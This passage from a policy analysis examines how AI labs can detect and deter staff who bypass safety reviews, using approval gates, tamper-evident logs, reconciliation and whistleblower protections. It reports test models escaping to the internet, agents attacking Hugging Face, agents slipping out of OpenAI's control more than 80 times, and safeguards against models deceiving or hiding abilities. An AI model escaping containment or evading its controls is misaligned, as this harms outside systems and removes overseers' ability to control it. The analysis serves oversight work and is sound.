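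Toner could test the claim without understanding the additions, by asking for the approvals and seeing whether they existed. A director is well placed to make such a request, but a junior engineer who doubted the same claim might not have known whom to ask.

The second dispute was about whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed the joint board's review. Altman reportedly wrote that OpenAI's legal team had said it did not. OpenAI's lead counsel contradicted this, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The evidence included a screenshot said to come from the Slack messages of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

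Murati described what was probably the same episode in sworn testimony heard in court in May 2026 during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

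If Murati is right, this case resembles those in which researchers wrongly label their work as exempt. But the reports do not show that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the board's review, so the bypass may never have happened.

Altman could also have been mistaken, for example because he misunderstood a lawyer's advice or repeated a colleague's wrong account of the approvals. The minutes of the joint board and any written legal advice would help show what he had reason to believe, but neither is public. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and director, assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages criticising Altman and another executive. He sent them as disappearing messages, and outsiders have not been able to read them in full.

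The witnesses have their own interests. Toner and McCauley were on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. But Murati also signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, and she later testified under penalty of perjury. She and Toner described different events, but their accounts together make an innocent misunderstanding somewhat less likely.

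The trial did not settle the question. Musk, who owns a competitor, accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict was on the nonprofit mission, so it does not show whether the jurors believed Murati about the safety board.

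Toner and McCauley argued in the *Economist*, based on their time as directors, that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, as Fortune (2024) reported. The disputed approvals give some support to the narrower point that directors should see a review's records themselves and not rely on the chief executive's summary.

### What OpenAI reported about itself

xAI admitted the Grok changes only after users had complained, and Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India. OpenAI was more forthcoming about the attack on Hugging Face, although the attack was already public when it published a detailed account on 26 August 2026.

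The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that in late May an internal team noticed models in testing using a flaw to reach the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by AI agents (models carrying out tasks on their own), which were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

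Hugging Face detected and shut down the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED. OpenAI conceded in its report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

This was probably not a bypass, because nothing in these accounts suggests that the on-call staff hid the alert or lacked the authority to let the evaluation continue. They seem to have made a bad decision in good faith. But an outsider who saw only the attack could not have known whether staff had made a mistake or an engineer had ignored an order to stop. OpenAI could reconstruct what happened because it had a record of the alert and knew what the staff had decided.

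California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing its models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. The complaint's introduction makes this charge in general terms, and no court has ruled on it.

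The lawsuit also raises doubts about how much labs disclose voluntarily. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The public list may therefore cover only about a third of them, though the two figures may use different definitions and many of the undisclosed incidents could be minor.

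Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and the complaint says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Without those details, no one outside OpenAI can tell whether any of the other incidents involved an employee who skipped a review.

### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can also compare a new model with the company's published commitments, much as critics of the Marseille institute compared its papers with its ethics approvals. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, did this in February 2026, within about a week of OpenAI releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

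Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place. If so, OpenAI may have broken the law as well as its promise, because a California law known as SB 53 has required large AI companies since January to publish safety frameworks and follow them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

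OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the full review process and had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

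Those tests were indirect because, OpenAI says, it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another group that follows AI policy, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

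OpenAI published its interpretation of its own framework, so critics could challenge it. Even if that interpretation was wrong, this was not a hidden evasion. The timing is more troubling, because OpenAI explained the disputed rule in the same document that introduced the model and may have chosen the interpretation to suit the model. A dated record showing that the Safety Advisory Group had adopted the interpretation before it saw the test results would largely remove that suspicion.

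The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Penalties could reach millions of dollars. The November complaint against OpenAI was a separate case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

The Midas Project could work quickly because both documents were public. The same comparison would not have revealed the India test, which Microsoft ran without announcing that it was using GPT-4.

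### How much can seven incidents show?

The table includes incidents that may not have been bypasses, because leaving them out would mean deciding disputes that are still open. The delay runs from the act in question to the trigger, except where noted.

| Incident | Who acted | Trigger | Delay | What is disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An xAI employee | Users reading the system prompt | Unknown | Whether xAI required a review at the time |
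| Grok, May 2025 | An unnamed person at xAI | Users seeing irrelevant replies | Less than a day | Who did it, why, and how they got past the review |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft, OpenAI's partner | An employee telling a director | Unknown for the board; years until Microsoft's public confirmation | What OpenAI's leaders knew at the time |
| Three additions to GPT-4, 2022 | OpenAI's chief executive | A director asking for documents | Unknown | Whether he lied or was mistaken |
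| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI's chief executive | OpenAI's lead counsel contradicting him | Unknown | Whether he lied, and whether the model skipped review |
| Tests before the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | OpenAI staff | An internal team, then a monitoring tool | More than a month from the first warning to the attack | Whether OpenAI broke its own policies |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | OpenAI as a company | A watchdog group reading public documents | About a week | Whether the rule applied |

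Insiders raised the problem in the three older OpenAI cases, and users did so in both xAI cases. None of the seven cases came to light through a routine audit of a lab's approvals. Labs may rarely do such audits, or they may keep the results private.

The list is biased towards products that the public can see, such as Grok. Both Grok incidents involved a small edit that one person could make. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power and usually more people, so it should be harder to hide from colleagues, even if it is easier to hide from the public.

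OpenAI appears in five of the seven rows, but this doesn't show that its staff evade review more often than those of other labs. A boardroom dispute, a lawsuit with sworn testimony and a state investigation have exposed its internal affairs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not had the same combination of scrutiny, so their absence from the table is weak evidence that they follow their rules more closely. Calculating how often each company's staff bypass review would require knowing how many pieces of work needed it and how many went ahead without it.

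## How can a lab make unreviewed work show up in its own records?

A lab could count the work that went ahead without review if its computers blocked anything that had no approval on file. Hospitals can't do this for most medical research. William Halford, for example, needed a vaccine, a syringe and a hotel room, and he could get all of them without going through his ethics committee. Staff at a frontier lab need large numbers of specialised chips and a copy of the model, and the lab controls both.

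A review gate is a point where work cannot proceed without a recorded approval. If submitting work is voluntary, someone who skips review leaves nothing in the reviewers' files. To get past a gate, that person has to cite an approval meant for other work, claim an exception or persuade an administrator to let the job through, and each of these leaves a record with a name and a date.

### Google's gate for software

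Google has long used a gate of this kind to protect its users' data from its own employees. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes the system as it stood in May 2024, explains that the aim is to prevent any employee acting alone from reaching that data without authorisation. It makes no difference whether the person is malicious, has had an account stolen or received access by mistake. (Borg is the software that assigns programs to Google's machines.)

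Most changes to Google's code need approval from at least one engineer other than the author. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and attaches a signed certificate identifying the exact source code it used. When an employee asks Borg to run the program, Borg checks it against a written policy for that service, which can't be changed without review. By default, the policy accepts only code and settings that have gone through the normal submission process, which generally includes review. A program that fails the check doesn't start, even if the employee is otherwise entitled to run it, while one that passes gets the credentials it needs to reach data and other services. Software also compares running jobs with the current policies at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that don't comply.

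Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* explains that permissions alone are not enough, because a developer with permission to run programs might run a test version by accident or skip the testing when in a hurry. xAI's review of prompt changes seems to have had this weakness, since someone edited Grok's instructions without completing the review.

Google (2019) credited its gate with reducing insider risk, but the 2024 account gives no count of programs blocked or employees caught, so it is unclear how well the gate stops a determined insider. The compliance team used to check some systems by hand, including those for financial reporting, and the 2024 account reports that automating many of these checks allowed the team to cover more services. Google has also shown that a company running hundreds of thousands of jobs can operate such a gate every day.

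The precedent is also weakest for the work AI labs do most. Google found that human review before deployment doesn't suit "iterative development of machine learning code", so it uses other controls there but doesn't describe them. A researcher may start dozens of slightly different runs in a week, and a colleague who had to read the code for each one would probably soon stop reading carefully. A lab would do better to have people review a project once and let software check each job against that approval.

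### Linking approvals to jobs

No lab seems to have published a complete system for doing this with safety reviews, but several have built parts of one. A complete system would start with a review record with a unique number, the responsible employee's name and a scope that software can check. For a frontier training run at OpenAI, the record could link to the safety documentation OpenAI now thinks such runs should require. The table shows an invented approval for testing a model.

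| Part of the scope | What the approval allows | Record to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One named version | Identity of the model the job loaded |
| Type of work | Tests only, no training | Whether the job saved a changed model |
| Amount of computing | 50,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) | Running total for that approval |
| Tools | Coding tools, no internet | Network and tool logs |
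| Safeguards | Monitoring switched on | The job's settings |
| People | Twelve named employees | Account that started the job |
| Dates | 1 to 30 June | Start and end times |

Every computing job would then have to cite a record number, and the software that assigns chips would look up the record before starting the job. OpenAI could add such a check to Control Room, its existing central system for stopping research models. The system connects every research workload that runs a model, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. When someone orders a job to stop, the system marks the job's identifier, and the job's next request for model output fails, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests for model output until service returns. The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier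 models, and the company is extending it to others.

In these accounts, Control Room blocks a job after someone has decided to stop it. A review gate would instead need to block every job by default until it is approved. OpenAI did something similar by hand after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. It paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume.

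Access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, should also require an approval number, because anyone who copies the weights to other machines can run the model without passing the gate. Releases should require one too, both for new models and for changes to a chatbot's standing instructions, since the unreviewed change at xAI was only an edit to such instructions.

A gate works only on machines that the lab controls. Microsoft had its own copy of GPT-4 when it ran the India test, so a gate at OpenAI would not have stopped it. Anthropic addressed this problem in 2025 by requiring partners that host its models to have equivalent security, including audit logs and a procedure for approving access when they deploy a model. A lab could also ask partners for those logs and compare them with its own approvals.

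### Approval by a second person

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, an employee who wants access to model weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. The paper lists this among more than a hundred security controls that the company introduced for its more capable models.

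OpenAI described a similar arrangement in 2024 in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, which says that the policies for some types of access require approval from several people. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that access to unreleased weights is one of these types, and that changes to the infrastructure also need several approvals.

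Both companies introduced these controls mainly to prevent theft. Anthropic argues that a thief who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights if a second person must approve access. That is sensible, but its report doesn't show how often the second person refuses a request or whether the rule has ever caught anyone.

The report also excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats these protections are meant to handle. Anthropic defines them as any insiders who have continuing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Many of the researchers who could run an unreviewed experiment would fit that definition. Two-person authorisation might still catch them, but Anthropic didn't claim that its protections would.

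How much a second approver adds depends on what they know and whom they answer to. An approver who sees only a colleague's name and a one-line reason can do little more than decide whether the colleague seems trustworthy, so the request should appear next to the project's approved scope. The approver can then notice, for example, that the project was supposed to involve only testing. The approver should also come from outside the project, and the requester shouldn't get to choose them. If the approver also has to use a physical key, a false approval becomes much harder to produce than the signatures Joachim Boldt forged on a journal's form.

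Two people who both want the work to go ahead can still agree to approve it improperly. The log would then contain both their names, which may discourage the second person more than the first.

### Protecting the logs

A log is poor evidence if the people it describes can edit it, so each entry should go immediately to storage that a different team controls and that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

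A common way to make tampering visible, even if someone gets into that storage, is to have the software compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry and include it in the next one. If someone changes an old entry, its new hash won't match the copy in the following entry. An intruder could hide this by recomputing every later hash, so someone outside the team should regularly receive a copy of the latest one. The same method would also protect the approvals. The Marseille institute gave inspectors an approval that lacked one of its original conditions, and a hash recorded on the day of the decision would have shown that this version differed from the original.

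Google keeps the source code behind its programs for at least 18 months. A lab should keep its approvals and job records much longer, because each of the five medical evasions with a known start date lasted more than 18 months before anyone exposed it. Records of who ran what, and under which approval, take up very little space compared with a model.

### A month of computing jobs

Reconciliation means comparing two independent records to find entries without a match. Hal Jenson did it by hand when he compared Scott Reuben's abstracts with his hospital's approvals. A lab's software could do it every night for every job.

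Suppose 10,000 of the jobs a lab runs in one month need approval. Its gate checks approval numbers on most machines, but some older machines accept any number, and staff can override the gate in an emergency. At the end of the month, 9,700 of the jobs have cited a valid approval and 300 have not. The software compares each of those 9,700 jobs with the scope of the approval it cited, and 140 fall outside that scope.

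| | No valid number | Valid number, wrong scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical errors | 210 | 98 | 308 |
| Recorded exceptions | 75 | 30 | 105 |
| Cases for inquiry | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Total | 300 | 140 | 440 |

Most clerical errors are mundane, such as a mistyped number, a job that restarted after a crash without its number, or an approval that listed a model under an old name. But an evader could also claim to have made a typo, so the lab needs a strict test. A mismatch should count as clerical only if an approval that covered the job already existed when the job started. The lab can check this from the dates in the protected log, without judging the employee's character. An exception should count only if a person with the authority to grant it did so on record, and every other mismatch should go to inquiry.

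If the lab had checked only the approval numbers, it would have found 15 of the 27 cases for inquiry and missed the other 12. The same check would have accepted every Marseille paper that cited approval 09-022, because the approval was genuine, even though at least 235 of those papers described work outside its scope.

The number of jobs is also a poor guide to their importance. One of the 12 might be a nine-day run that cited an approval for short tests and saved a changed model at the end. Testing a model doesn't normally change its weights, so that job was probably training, and it could matter more than the other 26 cases combined. The lab should look first at the jobs that used the most computing or involved the most capable models.

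Resolving the month's 440 mismatches is manageable, at about 160 hours or roughly one full-time job, if a clerical error takes five minutes, an exception fifteen minutes and an inquiry four hours on average. The total depends heavily on the number of inquiries, which account for two-thirds of the time, and a single serious one could take weeks.

None of this would reveal a job that someone ran without the software that assigns chips, because it wouldn't be among the 10,000 listed jobs. To find it, the lab needs a record from the machines. Suppose the chips' meters record 2,000,000 hours of activity in a month, but the listed jobs account for only 1,994,000. The missing 6,000 hours are equivalent to about eight chips running all month. Maintenance or a faulty meter could explain the gap, but an engineer should be able to find the cause.

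Reconciliation can't show that reviewers were right to approve a project. If a team leaves a bad test result out of its safety case, it can still get a genuine approval and run only jobs that fit the approved scope. But because the test was itself a computing job, a reviewer could use the software to list every test the team ran on that model and compare the list with the results in the safety case. Teams discard plenty of tests for good reasons, such as a bug, so a missing result would be a reason to ask about it, not proof of dishonesty.

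### Emergencies and administrators

When work can't wait for a reviewer, Google lets a developer override its gate as an emergency measure, but the developer must submit a justification. The system logs the job's details with a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team responsible for the service. The daily check still looks for jobs that started this way.

An AI lab could copy most of this but be stricter about what counts as an emergency. Google's first priority in an outage is to restore the service, so it temporarily accepts unreviewed code. Delaying a research run until morning costs money, but customers usually don't notice. Urgent work at a lab might include investigating a model that has escaped its test environment, and a reviewer on call could approve that within minutes. Any override should expire after a day or so, and someone outside the team should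 examine it afterwards.

Counting overrides by team is also useful. A team that uses many of them may be avoiding review, but it may just as well have a slow reviewer or an overly narrow approval. Anthropic said its next steps included reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its own security controls and better tracking how quickly it resolves them.

Administrators are a harder problem because they maintain the gate and may be able to switch it off. Google says it tightly controls the systems that enforce its checks, but gives no details. One remedy is to divide the powers so that the people who run the computers can't edit approvals, the people who keep the approvals can't start jobs, and neither group controls the logs. An administrator would then need help from at least one other team to hide an unapproved job. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that it was reducing standing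 privileges, meaning access that employees hold permanently instead of requesting it when needed. OpenAI mainly wanted to contain misbehaving models, but the change also leaves fewer employees able to act without asking anyone.

If senior executives have the authority to overrule reviewers, a gate can let them keep it but require them to record each override under their own names in a log that the board can read. A director who heard that reviewers had approved three additions to a model could then look up the approvals, instead of having to ask management for the documents as Helen Toner did.

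### Small experiments and AI agents

Reviewing every tiny experiment would overwhelm a lab's reviewers, so the lab will probably exempt jobs below a certain size. But if the limit is 1,000 chip-hours, 60 runs of 500 chip-hours each would use 30,000 chip-hours without any of them needing review. Those runs might also be successive stages in training the same model.

A lab should add up the computing used for each project and each model, including the earlier versions the model was trained from, and require a review when the total passes a limit. Running many small experiments is a normal way to work, so most of the researchers affected will be honest, and the request for a review should not suggest misconduct.

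AI agents make it harder to say who started a job. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. These figures don't measure how many jobs the agents started, but no one could read that much output closely every day.

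Every job an agent starts should carry the name of the employee responsible for it and that employee's approval number. The agent should get no more access than the approval allows, and any agents it starts should come under the same name and limits. If an agent runs something outside the approved scope, the employee has to explain it. That doesn't necessarily mean the employee was evading review, since the agent may have misread its instructions. The log should therefore include those instructions, to show whether the employee told the agent to stay within the approval or to get the job done regardless.

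The second approver should also be a person. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, and OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest which type of access an employee should request, with people checking the suggestions. Such tools could help approvers handle more requests, but if AI models both generate and approve a request, no person has authorised the access.

### Would heavy controls slow research and encourage evasion?

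Security controls can slow research. OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August 2026 many of the training and evaluation jobs for its Astra model were still paused. It also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. But these burdens came from isolating models and watching what they do. Looking up an approval number takes almost no computing, so a review gate would mainly take up people's time in writing and reading applications.

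Some evidence suggests that a company can add reviews without a large delay. Anthropic said that its additional checks on code changes did not significantly slow its engineering, but it gave no measurements and had reason to present the change favourably. Google had an easier start than many companies would, because most of its teams already used the same tools and reviewed each other's code. It also began with volunteers who expected to benefit, and made the system mandatory later.

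The worry about evasion is more serious, because researchers who feel unfairly treated report more misbehaviour. Approving whole projects would spare researchers most of the paperwork, and they could get automatic approval for standard low-risk projects by filling in a form. They should also get a prompt answer, reasons for any refusal and a way to appeal. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, a sensible way to reduce the harm from delay.

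A gate would make evasion harder to hide, even if it made more people want to evade review. If someone forgot to apply or couldn't be bothered to, the job wouldn't start. Anyone determined to go ahead would usually have to make a false statement or misuse another approval, and either would leave better evidence than not applying does.

A lab could also use the same records to check whether its review process is too slow, since they show how long each application waited and when staff used an override. If overrides rise when waits get longer, the lab probably needs more reviewers or simpler applications, and disciplining the researchers would do little to fix the cause.

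## Can AI lab employees report a bypass safely?

In California, an employee who reports a bypass has legal protection if the company's published safety framework required the review. If only an internal policy required it, most employees have much less protection. Even a protected report may achieve nothing. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face, but the tests went ahead.

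Suppose an engineer notices that a colleague has let company staff start using a new model without the required safety review. This breaks company policy, but the model has done no harm so far, and the engineer doesn't know whether any law applies.

### What the laws cover

METR (2026) compares the state and European rules on frontier AI, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* examines California's in detail. New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, has no section on whistleblowers, so the table shows the state's general labour law instead. The last row covers a bill that has not become law.

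| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and the labour code | Employees | Any breach of law; for some safety staff, also catastrophic risks | A supervisor, a colleague able to investigate, or government (for catastrophic risks, the attorney general or a federal authority) | Damages, court orders, a fine of up to $10,000 |
| New York: Labor Law section 740 | Employees and contractors, current or former | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Usually a supervisor first, then a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
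| EU: Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former staff | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | The company, a public authority or, in some cases, the public | Reinstatement, full back pay |
| US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current or former | A breach of federal law involving AI, a neglected danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft of advanced AI | A supervisor, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

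In California, SB 53 requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to follow their published safety frameworks. METR puts the maximum fine for a breach at $1 million. An employee who reports such a breach is therefore reporting a violation of state law, and California's labour code already protected such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, not proof.

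The engineer should therefore start by reading the framework. OpenAI's framework covers staff use of a model only when the danger is that the model might get around human oversight, so the engineer would have to judge whether this model posed that danger. A court might also have to decide whether one employee's evasion counts as the company's failure to comply, especially if that employee hid it from managers. The engineer would have a stronger case if managers found out and left the model running. The case would also be stronger if the company then announced that it had followed its framework, because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about compliance.

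If the framework doesn't cover the skipped review, the engineer may have to rely on the protection for reporting catastrophic risks. This protection covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks courts may have to decide which employees qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible. The risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer would struggle to show good grounds for believing that an unreviewed model poses such a risk, since the review was supposed to find out how dangerous the model was.

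Contractors have neither protection, although labs often hire them to test models for safety. The maximum fine for retaliation is trivial for a company of this size, so the main deterrent is probably a lawsuit, in which the burden of proof shifts to the employer.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and leaves employees' existing rights intact. A report that a company has broken its framework should therefore fall under the state's general whistleblower law once the act takes effect.

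That law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, also protects reports of danger without a 50-casualty threshold. But before going to a public body, the engineer would normally have to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. The engineer can skip this step if, for example, they reasonably believe that the supervisor would let someone destroy evidence, or already knows and won't act. The law refers to an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", so it's unclear, as in California, whether it covers a colleague's secret bypass. If the engineer sues without any basis in law or fact, the court can order them to pay the company's legal fees.

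**The European Union.** Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch explain in their guide to the directive that it protects people who work in the EU or under an EU contract, along with colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to show that the punishment is unrelated to the report. National governments have put the directive into law unevenly, so protection may be weaker in some countries.

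The engineer's case is doubtful under EU law. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, and this model has not left the company. If the company later released the model in Europe, a complaint about a skipped safety assessment would probably be stronger.

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has accepted reports directly since November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes an anonymous inbox that lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. According to eucrim, the office aims to say within 14 working days whether it can handle a case and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

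An engineer in San Francisco can also use the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, but without EU protection against retaliation, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, adds that American staff may be protected under the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme if the company materially misled its shareholders. AIWI helped draft the channel's policies and thinks well of them, but says it can't verify the confidentiality protections in practice.

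Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Congress had passed neither version when they wrote in August.

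The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would help contractors, and it would protect reports that someone has failed to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger". A skipped review would not qualify merely because it broke the company's framework, since the duty to follow the framework comes from state law and the bill covers only breaches of federal law, so the engineer would still need some reason to think the model was dangerous.

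Congress could also weaken existing protections. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override state AI laws, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override them. If either became law and made companies' frameworks unenforceable in California, the engineer could lose the strongest argument for protection. That would depend largely on how the final text treated employment law.

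### Contracts that discourage reporting

In 2024 OpenAI asked a departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that he refused, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

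Since then, the law has changed more clearly than the industry's contracts have. SB 53 bars contracts that would prevent the reports it protects, and the federal bill would stop employees from signing away their rights, including through compulsory arbitration. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still describes AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a deterrent to reporting.

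Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill explicitly protects an employee who goes to the press. Illinois's new law may offer broader protection from January 2027, since METR notes that one provision doesn't limit who can receive a report. An employee considering talking to outsiders therefore needs legal advice first. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had to defend their contact with outsiders.

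It can also be hard to tell whether a dismissal is retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Other employees may still conclude that she was punished for objecting, and those unsure of winning a retaliation lawsuit may decide not to report.

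### The labs' own reporting channels

Of the three companies' safety policies, Anthropic's 2025 version gave staff the clearest route, letting them report anonymously to a designated officer or, if necessary, the board. SB 53 now requires more than these policies describe. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports and responses. The Institute for Law & AI thinks all employees can probably use the channel to report breaches of law, though companies might not give all of them access.

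OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. METR reports that signatories promise not to retaliate against employees who report serious risks to the authorities, and to tell staff about their whistleblower policy once a year. Those notices go to employees, so outsiders may never see the full procedures. Publishing the procedures would let prospective employees check who receives reports and whether that person is also responsible for meeting a launch deadline.

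SB 53 requires a reasonable process but doesn't specify who should run the reporting channel. The institute warns that staff may hesitate to use a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a complaint. Companies may also be able to identify who sent an anonymous report, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying. If only three people knew that a model had skipped review, anonymity would give little protection to an engineer who reported it. It would also have given little protection to the doctors who reported Paolo Macchiarini.

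The law lets employees use the anonymous channel if they act in good faith, but it bans retaliation only if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. An engineer who reported an honest but weak suspicion could therefore have no claim if the company found out and retaliated.

### Two warnings at OpenAI

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026), a *New York Times* account, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

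The *Times* saw the messages, so the warning and the reply are well documented. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to discuss the matter. According to an AI-generated summary in the Straits Times' reprint of the article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported issues. In the article, outside researchers also said OpenAI had at first disregarded security flaws they found. As summarised, the company's response seems to address that complaint more directly than the employees' warning.

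Nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI punished the two employees. They were free to report, at least to their own executives, and they got an answer. But the people who received the warning were also responsible for releasing the models on time, and they put the schedule first. Stronger protection against retaliation would not have changed that decision. OpenAI's broader monitoring since the attack seems close to what the employees wanted.

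As far as the account shows, the executives made the decision openly, so it was not a bypass. But a report of a bypass could meet the same response. If the engineer tells a manager who needs the new model for a deadline, the manager may approve the bypass afterwards and consider the matter closed.

Reporting to a government agency doesn't guarantee action either. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's emergency services office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The state's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The EU's AI Office can investigate and enforce the AI Act, but has had its enforcement powers only since August.

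### Making sure someone acts on a report

The medical cases and the OpenAI warnings both suggest that a report should go to someone who doesn't depend on the work continuing. At the Karolinska Institute, the doctors' complaint about Macchiarini went to a university head who wanted to keep him and who cleared him. At a lab, the recipient should be outside the project's management line and have the authority to pause the model while checking the report. An independent recipient without that authority might only pass the report back to the project's managers.

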